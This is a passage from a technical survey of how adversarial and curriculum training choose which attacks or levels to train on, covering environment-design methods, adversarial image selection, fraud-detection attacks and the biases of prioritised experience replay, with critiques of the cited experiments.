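Sokoban is also where random selection did worst. A level is impossible if even one box or storage square is out of reach, so the defender learns nothing from most random levels. Selecting by learnability did almost as badly, at 2%, probably because a new defender solves so few levels that nearly all of them score zero. Random levels can therefore be adequate for one task and nearly useless for another.

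Selection from a random pool also gets harder as levels get larger. Defenders trained by replay with the new score solved 84% of the test levels when the training levels were key mazes of 13 by 13 squares, but only 43% when they were 21 by 21. With the larger mazes, defenders solved 80% when trained with a generator that learned from the same score and built each maze as the defender explored it. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues had expected trained generators to do better in such large spaces of levels. In the 13 by 13 mazes, a run with the generator took almost four times as long as a replay run.

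### Adding errors about what happens next

*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) keeps positive value loss in a level's score and adds two terms. The first term comes from a recurrent network that learns to predict the next state. Its average error over an episode raises the level's score, on the view that a defender probably hasn't mastered a level whose behaviour is still hard to predict. The second term estimates how much training on a level helps with others. After the defender trains on a level, the program measures how far the scores of the levels replayed next have fallen and credits the level with the average fall. This estimate is rough because the defender trains on several levels at once.

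The program uses these scores in ACCEL's loop of replay and editing. The next table compares TRACED with the other methods on 12 test mazes (ten runs per method) and on six terrains for a simulated two-legged walker (five runs per method). The replay method in the table is the version that learns only from replayed levels.

| Method | Mazes solved, 10,000 updates | Mazes solved, 20,000 updates | Walker's return, 10,000 updates | Walker's return, 20,000 updates |
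|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 23% | 41% | 2.5 | −1.6 |
| Prioritized Level Replay | 45% | 65% | 6.1 | −1.9 |
| ACCEL | 54% | 60% | 49.7 | 62.7 |
| TRACED | 66% | Not reported | 90.0 | Not reported |

TRACED beat domain randomisation by a wide margin in both settings. In the mazes, it did so whether the two methods were matched on updates or on training time. The fairest comparison is 66% for TRACED after 10,000 updates (13.8 hours) against 41% for domain randomisation after 20,000 (12.4 hours).

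Prioritized Level Replay did no better than domain randomisation on the walker. It was 3.6 points ahead after 10,000 updates, but the standard errors were 11 and 15 points, and the two were tied after 20,000. In the mazes, it did much better than random selection. Its result there after 20,000 updates nearly equalled TRACED's at 10,000, but it took more than twice as long. So whether this method beats random selection depends on the task, even when the same research group runs the experiments.

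Cho and colleagues also compared TRACED with Sampling for Learnability in the four-robot version of JaxNav. The two methods performed about equally well over three runs, with about a fifth of the training that Rutherford and colleagues had used. Improved scoring methods based partly on a critic can therefore compete with measured success rates, but three short runs are weak evidence that the two methods are equally good.

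### Choosing which images to attack

In image classification, every training image can have its own attack, so the choice is which images to spend the computation on. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, attack a quarter of the images in each batch with projected gradient descent and train on the others unaltered. Their score is calculated from the classifier's outputs. The margin $M(x)$ is the output for the correct class minus the highest output for any other class, and the chance of selecting an image is proportional to

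$$w(x) = \frac{1}{|M(x)| + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose three images have margins of 5, 0.5 and −5. Their weights are about 0.2, 2 and 0.2, so the middle one has an 83% chance of selection in a single draw and each of the others has about 8%. The classifier is confidently right about the image with margin 5 and confidently wrong about the one with −5. The rule favours uncertain cases over both, much as $p(1-p)$ does.

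A second rule favours images whose training gradient points in the same direction as the batch's average gradient. Ye and colleagues compared both rules with attacking a random quarter of the images and with attacking every image. They used a 40-step attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

| Images attacked in training | MNIST, under attack | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
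| None | 0.0% | 89.3% | 11.6% |
| Random quarter | 89.0% | 71.3% | 30.2% |
| Quarter chosen by gradient | 90.8% | 73.5% | 32.2% |
| Quarter chosen by margin | 91.3% | 79.3% | 40.3% |
| All | 91.1% | 78.7% | 38.0% |

On CIFAR-10, selection by margin beat random selection by ten points and slightly beat attacking every image. Selection by gradient beat random selection by only two points, although it needs a separate gradient for each image.

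The ten-point gain may be an overestimate. Ye and colleagues don't report how many training runs they made or how much the results varied. The random version also classified unaltered images less accurately than the version that attacked every image, although training on fewer attacks usually improves that accuracy, so this baseline may have come from a poor run. The baseline that attacked every image also looks weak. It reached 38% accuracy under a 40-step attack, while in Jia and colleagues' tests, ordinary adversarial training gave a small CIFAR-10 classifier 53% accuracy under a ten-step attack.

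Selection cut the number of attacked images by three quarters, but training time on CIFAR-10 fell by only 22%, from 256 to 199 minutes. Scoring and training on the unaltered images also take time.

In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) object that a margin describes the classifier only at a single point. They prove that a classifier can have a large margin and a very low loss on an image while its outputs change sharply nearby, though the proof does not show that such cases are common.

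The method makes a modified copy of each image, for instance by flipping it or erasing a patch, and divides the change in the classifier's outputs by the change in the image. It then attacks the images with the highest ratios. Suppose two copies each differ from their originals by 4 units, and the outputs change by 2 for the first image and 8 for the second. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, so the method attacks the second image before the first.

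The ratio cannot exceed the steepest change in the neighbourhood that contains both the image and its copy, so a high score is evidence of instability. A low score is only weak evidence of stability, because another modification might have revealed a sharper change. A flipped photograph also differs from the original far more than an attacked one does, so instability over that distance doesn't necessarily mean instability under tiny pixel changes.

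Asante and colleagues report that attacking 20–30% of each batch gave robustness comparable to or higher than that of existing methods across four image datasets, with less training time than the other forms of adversarial training they timed. Such results show that fewer attacks can be enough. Attributing the robustness to the score requires a comparison with attacks on a random subset of the same size.

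### Random search for fraudulent transactions

Random search is practical on tabular data because a program can often test a candidate very quickly. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (Melo, Bravo and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to detect credit-card fraud. An attack changes details the fraudster controls, such as the amount, the time or the card. Each change has a cost based on interviews with experts, from 3 for disguising the network connection to 49 for switching to a different card. The program then updates the features derived from these details, such as how often the card was used in the past day.

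Random search generates many combinations of changes to a transaction and succeeds if any of them gets past the model. Stochastic coordinate descent is more elaborate. It takes one feature at a time in random order, tries different values, and keeps a change only if it improves the attack.

Random search is hard to beat in this setting. If each random candidate has a 5% chance of success, 50 candidates will include at least one success 92% of the time. Random search differs from random selection because the program tests every candidate on the model and keeps one that works. Comparing random search with guided search therefore tests ways of generating candidates, and the model could still train on a random sample of the successful attacks.

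Melo and colleagues found that adversarial training prevented a performance loss of about 30% under moderate attacks, but reduced performance by 4–7% when there was no attack. They compared training with and without attacks, so these figures don't measure the benefit of choosing which attacks to train on.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both defenders should draw from the same pool of attacks. If the guided method filters out some attacks before scoring, such as impossible ones, the random baseline should too, because otherwise the result may reflect the filter alone. Rutherford and colleagues' version that treats all partly solved levels alike is a good model, because it separates the effect of the filter from that of the ranking. The pool's limits can also reverse a result, as happened with PAIRED when the random mazes were allowed as many obstacles as PAIRED's.

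The compute budget should include everything needed to produce the scores, such as trial episodes, extra network passes, critic training and any expert policies prepared beforehand. The random baseline can use the same time for more training. Counting only training updates leaves out the extra computation for scoring, and counting only attacked images exaggerates the savings, as the CIFAR-10 timings show.

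All methods should also get equal tuning. Cho and colleagues tried three values for each of TRACED's two new weights but mostly kept published settings for the other methods. They also stopped TRACED at 10,000 updates because its performance fluctuated in longer runs. A baseline should get the same number of tuning trials and the same choice of when to stop, and experimenters should make that choice without looking at the final test results.

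Results from a small number of runs can mislead. With the state-prediction error removed, TRACED solved 40% of the mazes in one of the paper's tables and 60% in another, although the settings appear to be identical. With the credit for helping other levels removed, it solved 65% in the first table and 50% in the second. Removing the state-prediction error was therefore the more harmful change in the first table but not in the second.

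The spread between runs indicates how many are needed. In Mead and colleagues' standard mazes, the random defenders had a standard error of 5 points over eight runs, which implies a standard deviation of about 14 points. If a guided method varied as much, eight runs of each would give a standard error of about 7 points on the difference. To measure a gain of 3 points with a standard error of 1.5, an experimenter would need about 175 runs of each method. Detecting a large effect, such as the gap between 3% and 52% in the key mazes, takes far fewer runs.

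Finally, the test should include attacks that neither defender trained on and that played no part in the scoring. New random levels from the training generator can't reveal a weakness to something the generator never produces, even though the levels themselves are unseen. Similarly, testing with a 40-step attack after training with a 10-step one makes the attack stronger but doesn't change its kind. A better test adds attacks from a different method and reports the worst cases as well as the average. It measures the worst cases in a fresh run so that bad luck doesn't count as a weakness.

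## Why can a high-scoring attack be a poor one to train on?

Some high-scoring attacks are useless because no policy could survive them. In environment design, regret scores were often high for levels the defender had already mastered. A score based on the TD error can mislead even when every attack is solvable. Nearly all the research on this last problem concerns ordinary experience replay, where the program selects recorded steps and nobody attacks the agent, so applying it to attacks is mostly inference.

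### Errors that training can't remove

Suppose a gust of wind hits a simulated drone, and chance alone decides whether the drone reaches its destination. The return is 0 or 10 with equal probability. An exact critic predicts 5, so the TD error is +5 or −5, and its absolute value is 5 on every visit. The defender has nothing to learn from the gust, because every policy earns 5 on average.

Suppose the buffer holds the gust and nine other attacks, all with an absolute error of 5, and the program draws attacks in proportion to their errors. The gust gets 10% of the draws. If training cuts the errors of the other nine to 0.5 while the gust's stays at 5, the gust's share rises to 53%, so the defender spends more of its training on the gust as it learns about the other attacks.

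Other scores have the same problem. Positive value loss gives the gust an average score of 2.5. The gap between the best return and the critic's prediction is 5 after one lucky success. Even the learnability score $p(1-p)$ is at its maximum because the drone succeeds half the time, so it only suits tasks with deterministic outcomes.

The signed errors average to zero, so a program could detect the noise by averaging them before taking the absolute value. This takes many attempts, since after 25 visits to the gust the average would still have a standard error of 1.

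An attack can itself be a source of noise. If the program draws the attack's strength at random and doesn't give it to the critic, returns will vary in ways the critic can't predict. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* (2026) adds that in continuous control, small changes to an observation or action can cause large swings in the value estimate, even for steps the agent has already learned well. Attacks on sensor readings make such changes, so some may score highly without exposing a weakness. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes large errors to corrupted data and to situations too complex for the network to represent.

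The noise matters more in some tasks than in others. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) compares TD errors with influence scores, which estimate how much each recorded step contributes to learning. In FrozenLake, a small grid world, weighting steps by TD error sped up learning almost as much as using influence scores. But TD error seemed less reliable in general for PPO, which learns from small batches of new experience and so is more affected by noise.

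*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) proposes prioritising by uncertainty instead. Disagreement between several critics is one measure of this. After enough gusts, all the critics would predict about 5, so their disagreement would be close to zero, but the TD error would be as large as before.

### How priorities change what the critic learns

Drawing surprising outcomes more often can also distort the critic's predictions. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that uneven sampling has the same average effect as uniform sampling with a different loss function. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of item $i$'s loss with respect to the critic's prediction, $p_i$ the item's priority, and $\bar p$ the average priority of the $N$ items in the buffer. The average gradient under prioritised sampling is

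$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{\sum_k p_k}\, g_i \;=\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{p_i}{\bar p}\, g_i$$

The right-hand side is a uniform average of the gradients, each multiplied by its item's relative priority. Doubling an item's relative priority therefore has the same average effect as doubling its weight in the loss.

For the squared loss $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$, the gradient has size $|\delta|$. A priority of $|\delta|^{\alpha}$ turns this into $|\delta|^{1+\alpha}$, which is the gradient of a loss proportional to $|\delta|^{2+\alpha}$. The correction weights divide by $|\delta|^{\alpha\beta}$, so the exponent of the loss becomes

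$$2 + \alpha - \alpha\beta$$

With full correction ($\beta = 1$), the exponent is 2 again, as in the ordinary squared loss. The table shows each attack's share of the critic's average update, using the four attacks from the earlier sampling example and $\alpha = 1$.

| Attack | Random, squared loss | Prioritised, squared loss | Prioritised, full correction | Prioritised, absolute loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
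| A (error 4) | 50% | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| B (error 2) | 25% | 18% | 25% | 25% |
| C (error 1) | 12.5% | 4.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| D (error 1) | 12.5% | 4.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Prioritising raises A's share from half to nearly three quarters, and full correction returns it to half. The last column uses the absolute loss $|\delta|$, whose gradient is the same size for every error, so A's share is larger only because A is drawn more often. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the last column's updates vary least from draw to draw among all combinations of loss and priorities with the same average update.

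The exponent affects the critic's predictions when outcomes are random. The mean minimises the squared loss and the median minimises the absolute loss, while higher powers give more weight to outliers. Suppose the buffer holds ten recorded attempts at surviving an attack, nine with a return of 0 and one with a return of 10. The correct prediction is 1, but with $\alpha = 1$ and no correction, the critic settles at 2.5. At that point, the success has an error of 7.5 and each failure has one of 2.5, so the program draws the success 25% of the time and the average drawn return is 2.5. A program that selected attacks by predicted return would then underestimate how dangerous this attack is.

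This distortion comes from replaying recorded outcomes. If the program instead reruns the attack each time, as Prioritized Level Replay does with levels, each run gives a new outcome drawn with the true odds, so frequent replay doesn't bias the average result for that attack.

To fix this, Fujimoto and colleagues use the absolute loss for large errors and the squared loss for small ones, with priorities of $\max(|\delta|^{\alpha}, 1)$ so that all errors below 1 are equally likely to be selected. They also derived the loss that gives the same average update with random sampling. The two versions performed about equally well on simulated robots. On the Humanoid robot, for example, the average return was 7,856 with the corrected priorities and 8,266 with the new loss and random sampling, compared with 6,438 for the original algorithm with random sampling and 5,629 with standard prioritised replay.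 The gain there came from the change in loss rather than from the choice of what to replay.

On ten Atari games, however, the median improvement over ordinary random sampling was 15% for standard prioritised replay, 24% for the corrected version and only 7% for the new loss with random sampling. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that some of these games have rare or long-delayed rewards, where prioritising should help most.

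Because of this equivalence, a useful control for experiments on stored attacks is to sample at random but weight the loss by the same scores. If this works as well as guided selection, the benefit comes from the weighting. Weighting can't replace selection when running the attacks takes most of the compute, because the program would still have to run attacks that get almost no weight.

### Errors caused by a wrong target

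The TD error compares a prediction with a target that usually contains another prediction, so a wrong target can make the error large. For example, in a two-step episode with a reward of 5 at the end and no discounting, the true value of both states is 5. If the critic predicts 5 for the first state and 9 for the second, the TD errors are $0 + 9 - 5 = 4$ and $5 - 9 = -4$. Training on the first step would push a correct prediction towards 9, whereas training on the second until its prediction fell to 5 would remove both errors.

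Ordinary prioritised replay draws these two steps equally often. Pleiss, Sutter and Schiffer (2025), in *Reliability-Adjusted Prioritized Experience Replay*, lower the priority of a step if large errors come after it in the same episode. Their method, ReaPER, uses the priority

$$\Psi_t = |\delta_t|\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i>t}|\delta_i|}{\sum_i |\delta_i|}\right)$$

The factor in brackets is the reliability of the target. In the example, it is $1 - 4/8 = 0.5$ for the first step and 1 for the second, so the priorities are 2 and 4. The program therefore draws the second step twice as often as the first and tends to correct the critic from the end of the episode backwards.

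Pleiss and colleagues prove that the critic's expected error is no larger with ReaPER than with ordinary prioritised replay, which in turn does no worse than random sampling. The proof assumes that the error in a target is at most a constant multiple of the sum of the later absolute TD errors. This is reasonable if predictions go wrong mainly because later predictions are wrong. For a defender with a poor policy, the bound must include an extra term, and the critic may never become fully accurate.

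Pleiss and colleagues tested ReaPER on agents that were not under attack. It reached the top score 21–29% faster than ordinary prioritised replay on three simple control tasks. On five Atari games, its peak score was 30% higher on average, but the gain varied a lot (standard deviation 28.5 points). The 2026 conference version reports that ReaPER also beat random sampling on control tasks and a set of ten Atari games.

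ReaPER doesn't solve the problem of noise. If the gust hits the drone on the last step of an episode, that step always has a reliability of 1 and an absolute error of 5, so its priority stays high. ReaPER also rates the steps before it as unreliable, even when their targets are correct.

### Different samples for the actor

Saglam and colleagues argue that prioritised replay also harms the actor, which learns to prefer the actions that the critic rates highly. If the actor trains mostly on steps the critic understands badly, it may learn the wrong preferences. Suppose rewards are deterministic, and let $\varepsilon$ be the critic's error for the current step (its prediction minus the true value) and $\varepsilon'$ its error for the next. The TD error is then

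$$\delta = \gamma\varepsilon' - \varepsilon$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and a TD error of 6, at least one of the two predictions must be off by 3 or more. But the error could be entirely in the next step's prediction, which leaves the current one safe for training the actor. A small TD error doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since the TD error is zero if both predictions are too high by 4.

The 2022 paper states the link between TD error and prediction error as a proven lemma, but the 2023 journal version assumes that it holds for some steps. Both versions also assume that an exact critic has no TD error, which is false when outcomes are random, as with the gust. And if the critic overestimates every action's value by the same amount, the actor's ranking of the actions doesn't change. The theory therefore shows how high-error steps can mislead the actor, but not that they usually do.

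A method called LA3P addresses this by training both networks on a randomly drawn half of each batch. For the other half, the critic gets mostly high-error steps and the actor gets mostly low-error ones. The networks share some training data because the critic evaluates the actor's choices. LA3P also uses the corrected losses from Fujimoto and colleagues.

Saglam and colleagues tested it with two standard actor-critic algorithms, SAC and TD3. The table shows SAC's average return over ten runs on five simulated robots.

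| Sampling | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Ant | Humanoid | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7,196 | 3,026 | 3,906 | 4,774 | 3,609 |
| Standard prioritised replay | 4,862 | 2,000 | 3,843 | 4,644 | 3,417 |
| Prioritised with corrected loss | 10,742 | 2,324 | 3,130 | 4,928 | 4,403 |
| LA3P | 12,102 | 3,918 | 4,976 | 5,492 | 5,449 |

Standard prioritised replay had a lower average return than random sampling on seven of the study's eight tasks with SAC and on five with TD3. LA3P did best on all five robots in the table, but it made no significant difference on two easier tasks. With LA3P, a million training steps took 47% longer than with standard prioritised replay for SAC and 63% longer for TD3.

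Saglam and colleagues also removed parts of LA3P one at a time, using TD3 and four of the robots. Removing the loss correction for prioritised samples reduced performance more on every robot than removing the shared samples, although they call the shared samples the most important part. On HalfCheetah, the return fell from 11,225 to 4,580 without the correction, and to 10,483 without the shared samples.

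The experiments didn't include a version without low-error sampling for the actor, although this sampling is the central idea. Training the actor on random samples, while still training the critic on prioritised ones, would show whether low-error samples help.

If the argument holds for adversarial training, the critic may need to train on attacks it predicts badly, and the defender's policy mostly on attacks the critic already predicts well. No published experiment appears to test this.

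### Mixing attacked and normal experience

In *Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration*, Behzadan and Hsu (2019) examine the effect of storing attacked steps in a Deep Q-Network's replay buffer. Their attacker alters each observation with a set probability, and every alteration changes the agent's action.

As a simplified example, suppose the target for a state is 10 after a normal step and 4 after an attacked one, and the critic has learned to predict 10. If 20% of the sampled steps are attacked, the average target is $0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 4 = 8.8$ and the average TD error is −1.2. Raising the attacked share to 80% lowers the average target to 5.2 and changes the average error to −4.8.

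Behzadan and Hsu call this a bias, and it is one if the critic should predict returns under normal conditions. If the same attacks will occur at the same rate in use, 8.8 is the correct prediction. But a critic that predicts 8.8 because it can't distinguish normal steps from attacked ones will have a permanent error of +1.2 on normal steps and −4.8 on attacked steps, much like the error from the gust. A critic that takes the attack as an input, like the one Schott and colleagues use, could learn both values.

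Behzadan and Hsu argue that the bias fades during training only if normal steps make up a growing share of the samples. They reduce this requirement to the condition that attacks occur less than half the time. This assumes that every attack succeeds, that the attacker accepts any wrong action instead of seeking the worst one, and that the program samples uniformly from the buffer. Even with these assumptions, the last step of the argument is unclear. A constant attack rate eventually gives a constant mix, not a growing share of normal steps, and one half is not a threshold in the calculation above.

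Their experiment is consistent with the condition. The attacks began after an agent had mastered balancing a pole on a cart. Its performance recovered fairly quickly with attacks on 20% or 40% of steps, but didn't recover during the experiment at 80% or 100%. They tested no rates between 40% and 80%, so the results don't locate a threshold.

Guided selection breaks the assumption of uniform sampling. When attacks begin in the example, normal steps have an error of 0 and attacked steps an error of 6. Prioritised replay would therefore draw almost only attacked steps at first, even if they made up just 20% of the buffer. With $\alpha = 1$ and no correction, the critic would eventually settle at 8, and attacked steps would make up a third of the draws. Behzadan and Hsu's published settings list prioritised replay, so their condition may not hold for their own agents either. Wei and colleagues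 avoid the problem by keeping attacked and normal driving in separate buffers and fixing the share drawn from each.

Behzadan and Hsu object that existing methods attack every state equally often, although mistakes do far more harm in some states than in others. Their remedy uses the critic to guide exploration, so that the agent is more likely to try an action if its Q-value is far below that of the best action. An attacker trained against the resulting agent needed more perturbations and did less damage than one trained against an agent that explored at random. However, the experiment compares guided and random choices of the agent's own exploratory actions rather than attacks, and the evidence is a few training curves from one simple task. It also doesn't measure whether the method reduces the bias in the TD errors.

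### Out-of-date scores

A step's stored TD error was computed with the critic as it was when the step was last replayed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that, as the network changes, a step with a large stored error may become easy and one that looked ordinary may become important.

A score that is too low lasts longer than one that is too high, because the program soon draws an overrated attack and corrects its score but may not return to an underrated one for a long time. Suppose a buffer holds 999 attacks with a score of 1 and one with a score of 0.1, and the program draws in proportion to the scores. It will take about 10,000 draws on average to reach the low-scoring attack. If the defender has meanwhile forgotten how to handle that attack and its true error is now 5, it should come up about once in 200 draws. Guided selection can therefore miss the attacks to which the defender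 has become vulnerable again.

The minimum priority of 1 that Fujimoto and colleagues introduced would shorten the wait in this example from 10,000 draws to 1,000. The staleness share in Prioritized Level Replay addresses the problem directly. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also takes the age of stored experience into account when training language models. If recent experience is favoured too strongly, though, the agent can forget what older experience taught it. *Integrating Novelty and Surprise for Experience Prioritization and Exploration* notes this risk in an earlier method.

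A critic that takes a description of the attack as input can update every score without running any attacks. This may partly explain AlignADV's advantage over selection by past results, but the two methods also differed in other ways, so how much stale scores matter for attacks is still unknown.

### Too many similar attacks

The critic scores each attack separately, so the highest-scoring attacks may all be versions of the same one. *Advances in Experience Replay* (2018) warns that replaying only the highest-priority steps reduces variety and leads to overfitting. The usual safeguard is to give every item some chance of selection.

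That safeguard may not be enough for attacks. Suppose a buffer holds ten slightly different ways of blurring a camera image, each with an error of 4, and ten unrelated attacks, each with an error of 1. Random selection would pick blur half the time, and selection in proportion to error would pick it 80% of the time. Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.6 only reduces this to 70%.

Outdated scores make the repetition worse. Training on one blurred image may teach the defender to handle all ten, but the other nine keep their old scores until the program replays them. Re-estimating the scores after each update would help, as would grouping similar attacks and drawing a group first, then an attack from it. No published work appears to have tested either remedy on attacks prioritised by TD error.

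The closest evidence comes from a prompt-injection study by He and colleagues, who suspected that PISmith's attacks were poor training data because they repeated strategies. He and colleagues trained on every successful attack, so their results don't show whether a score-based sampler would cause the same loss of variety.
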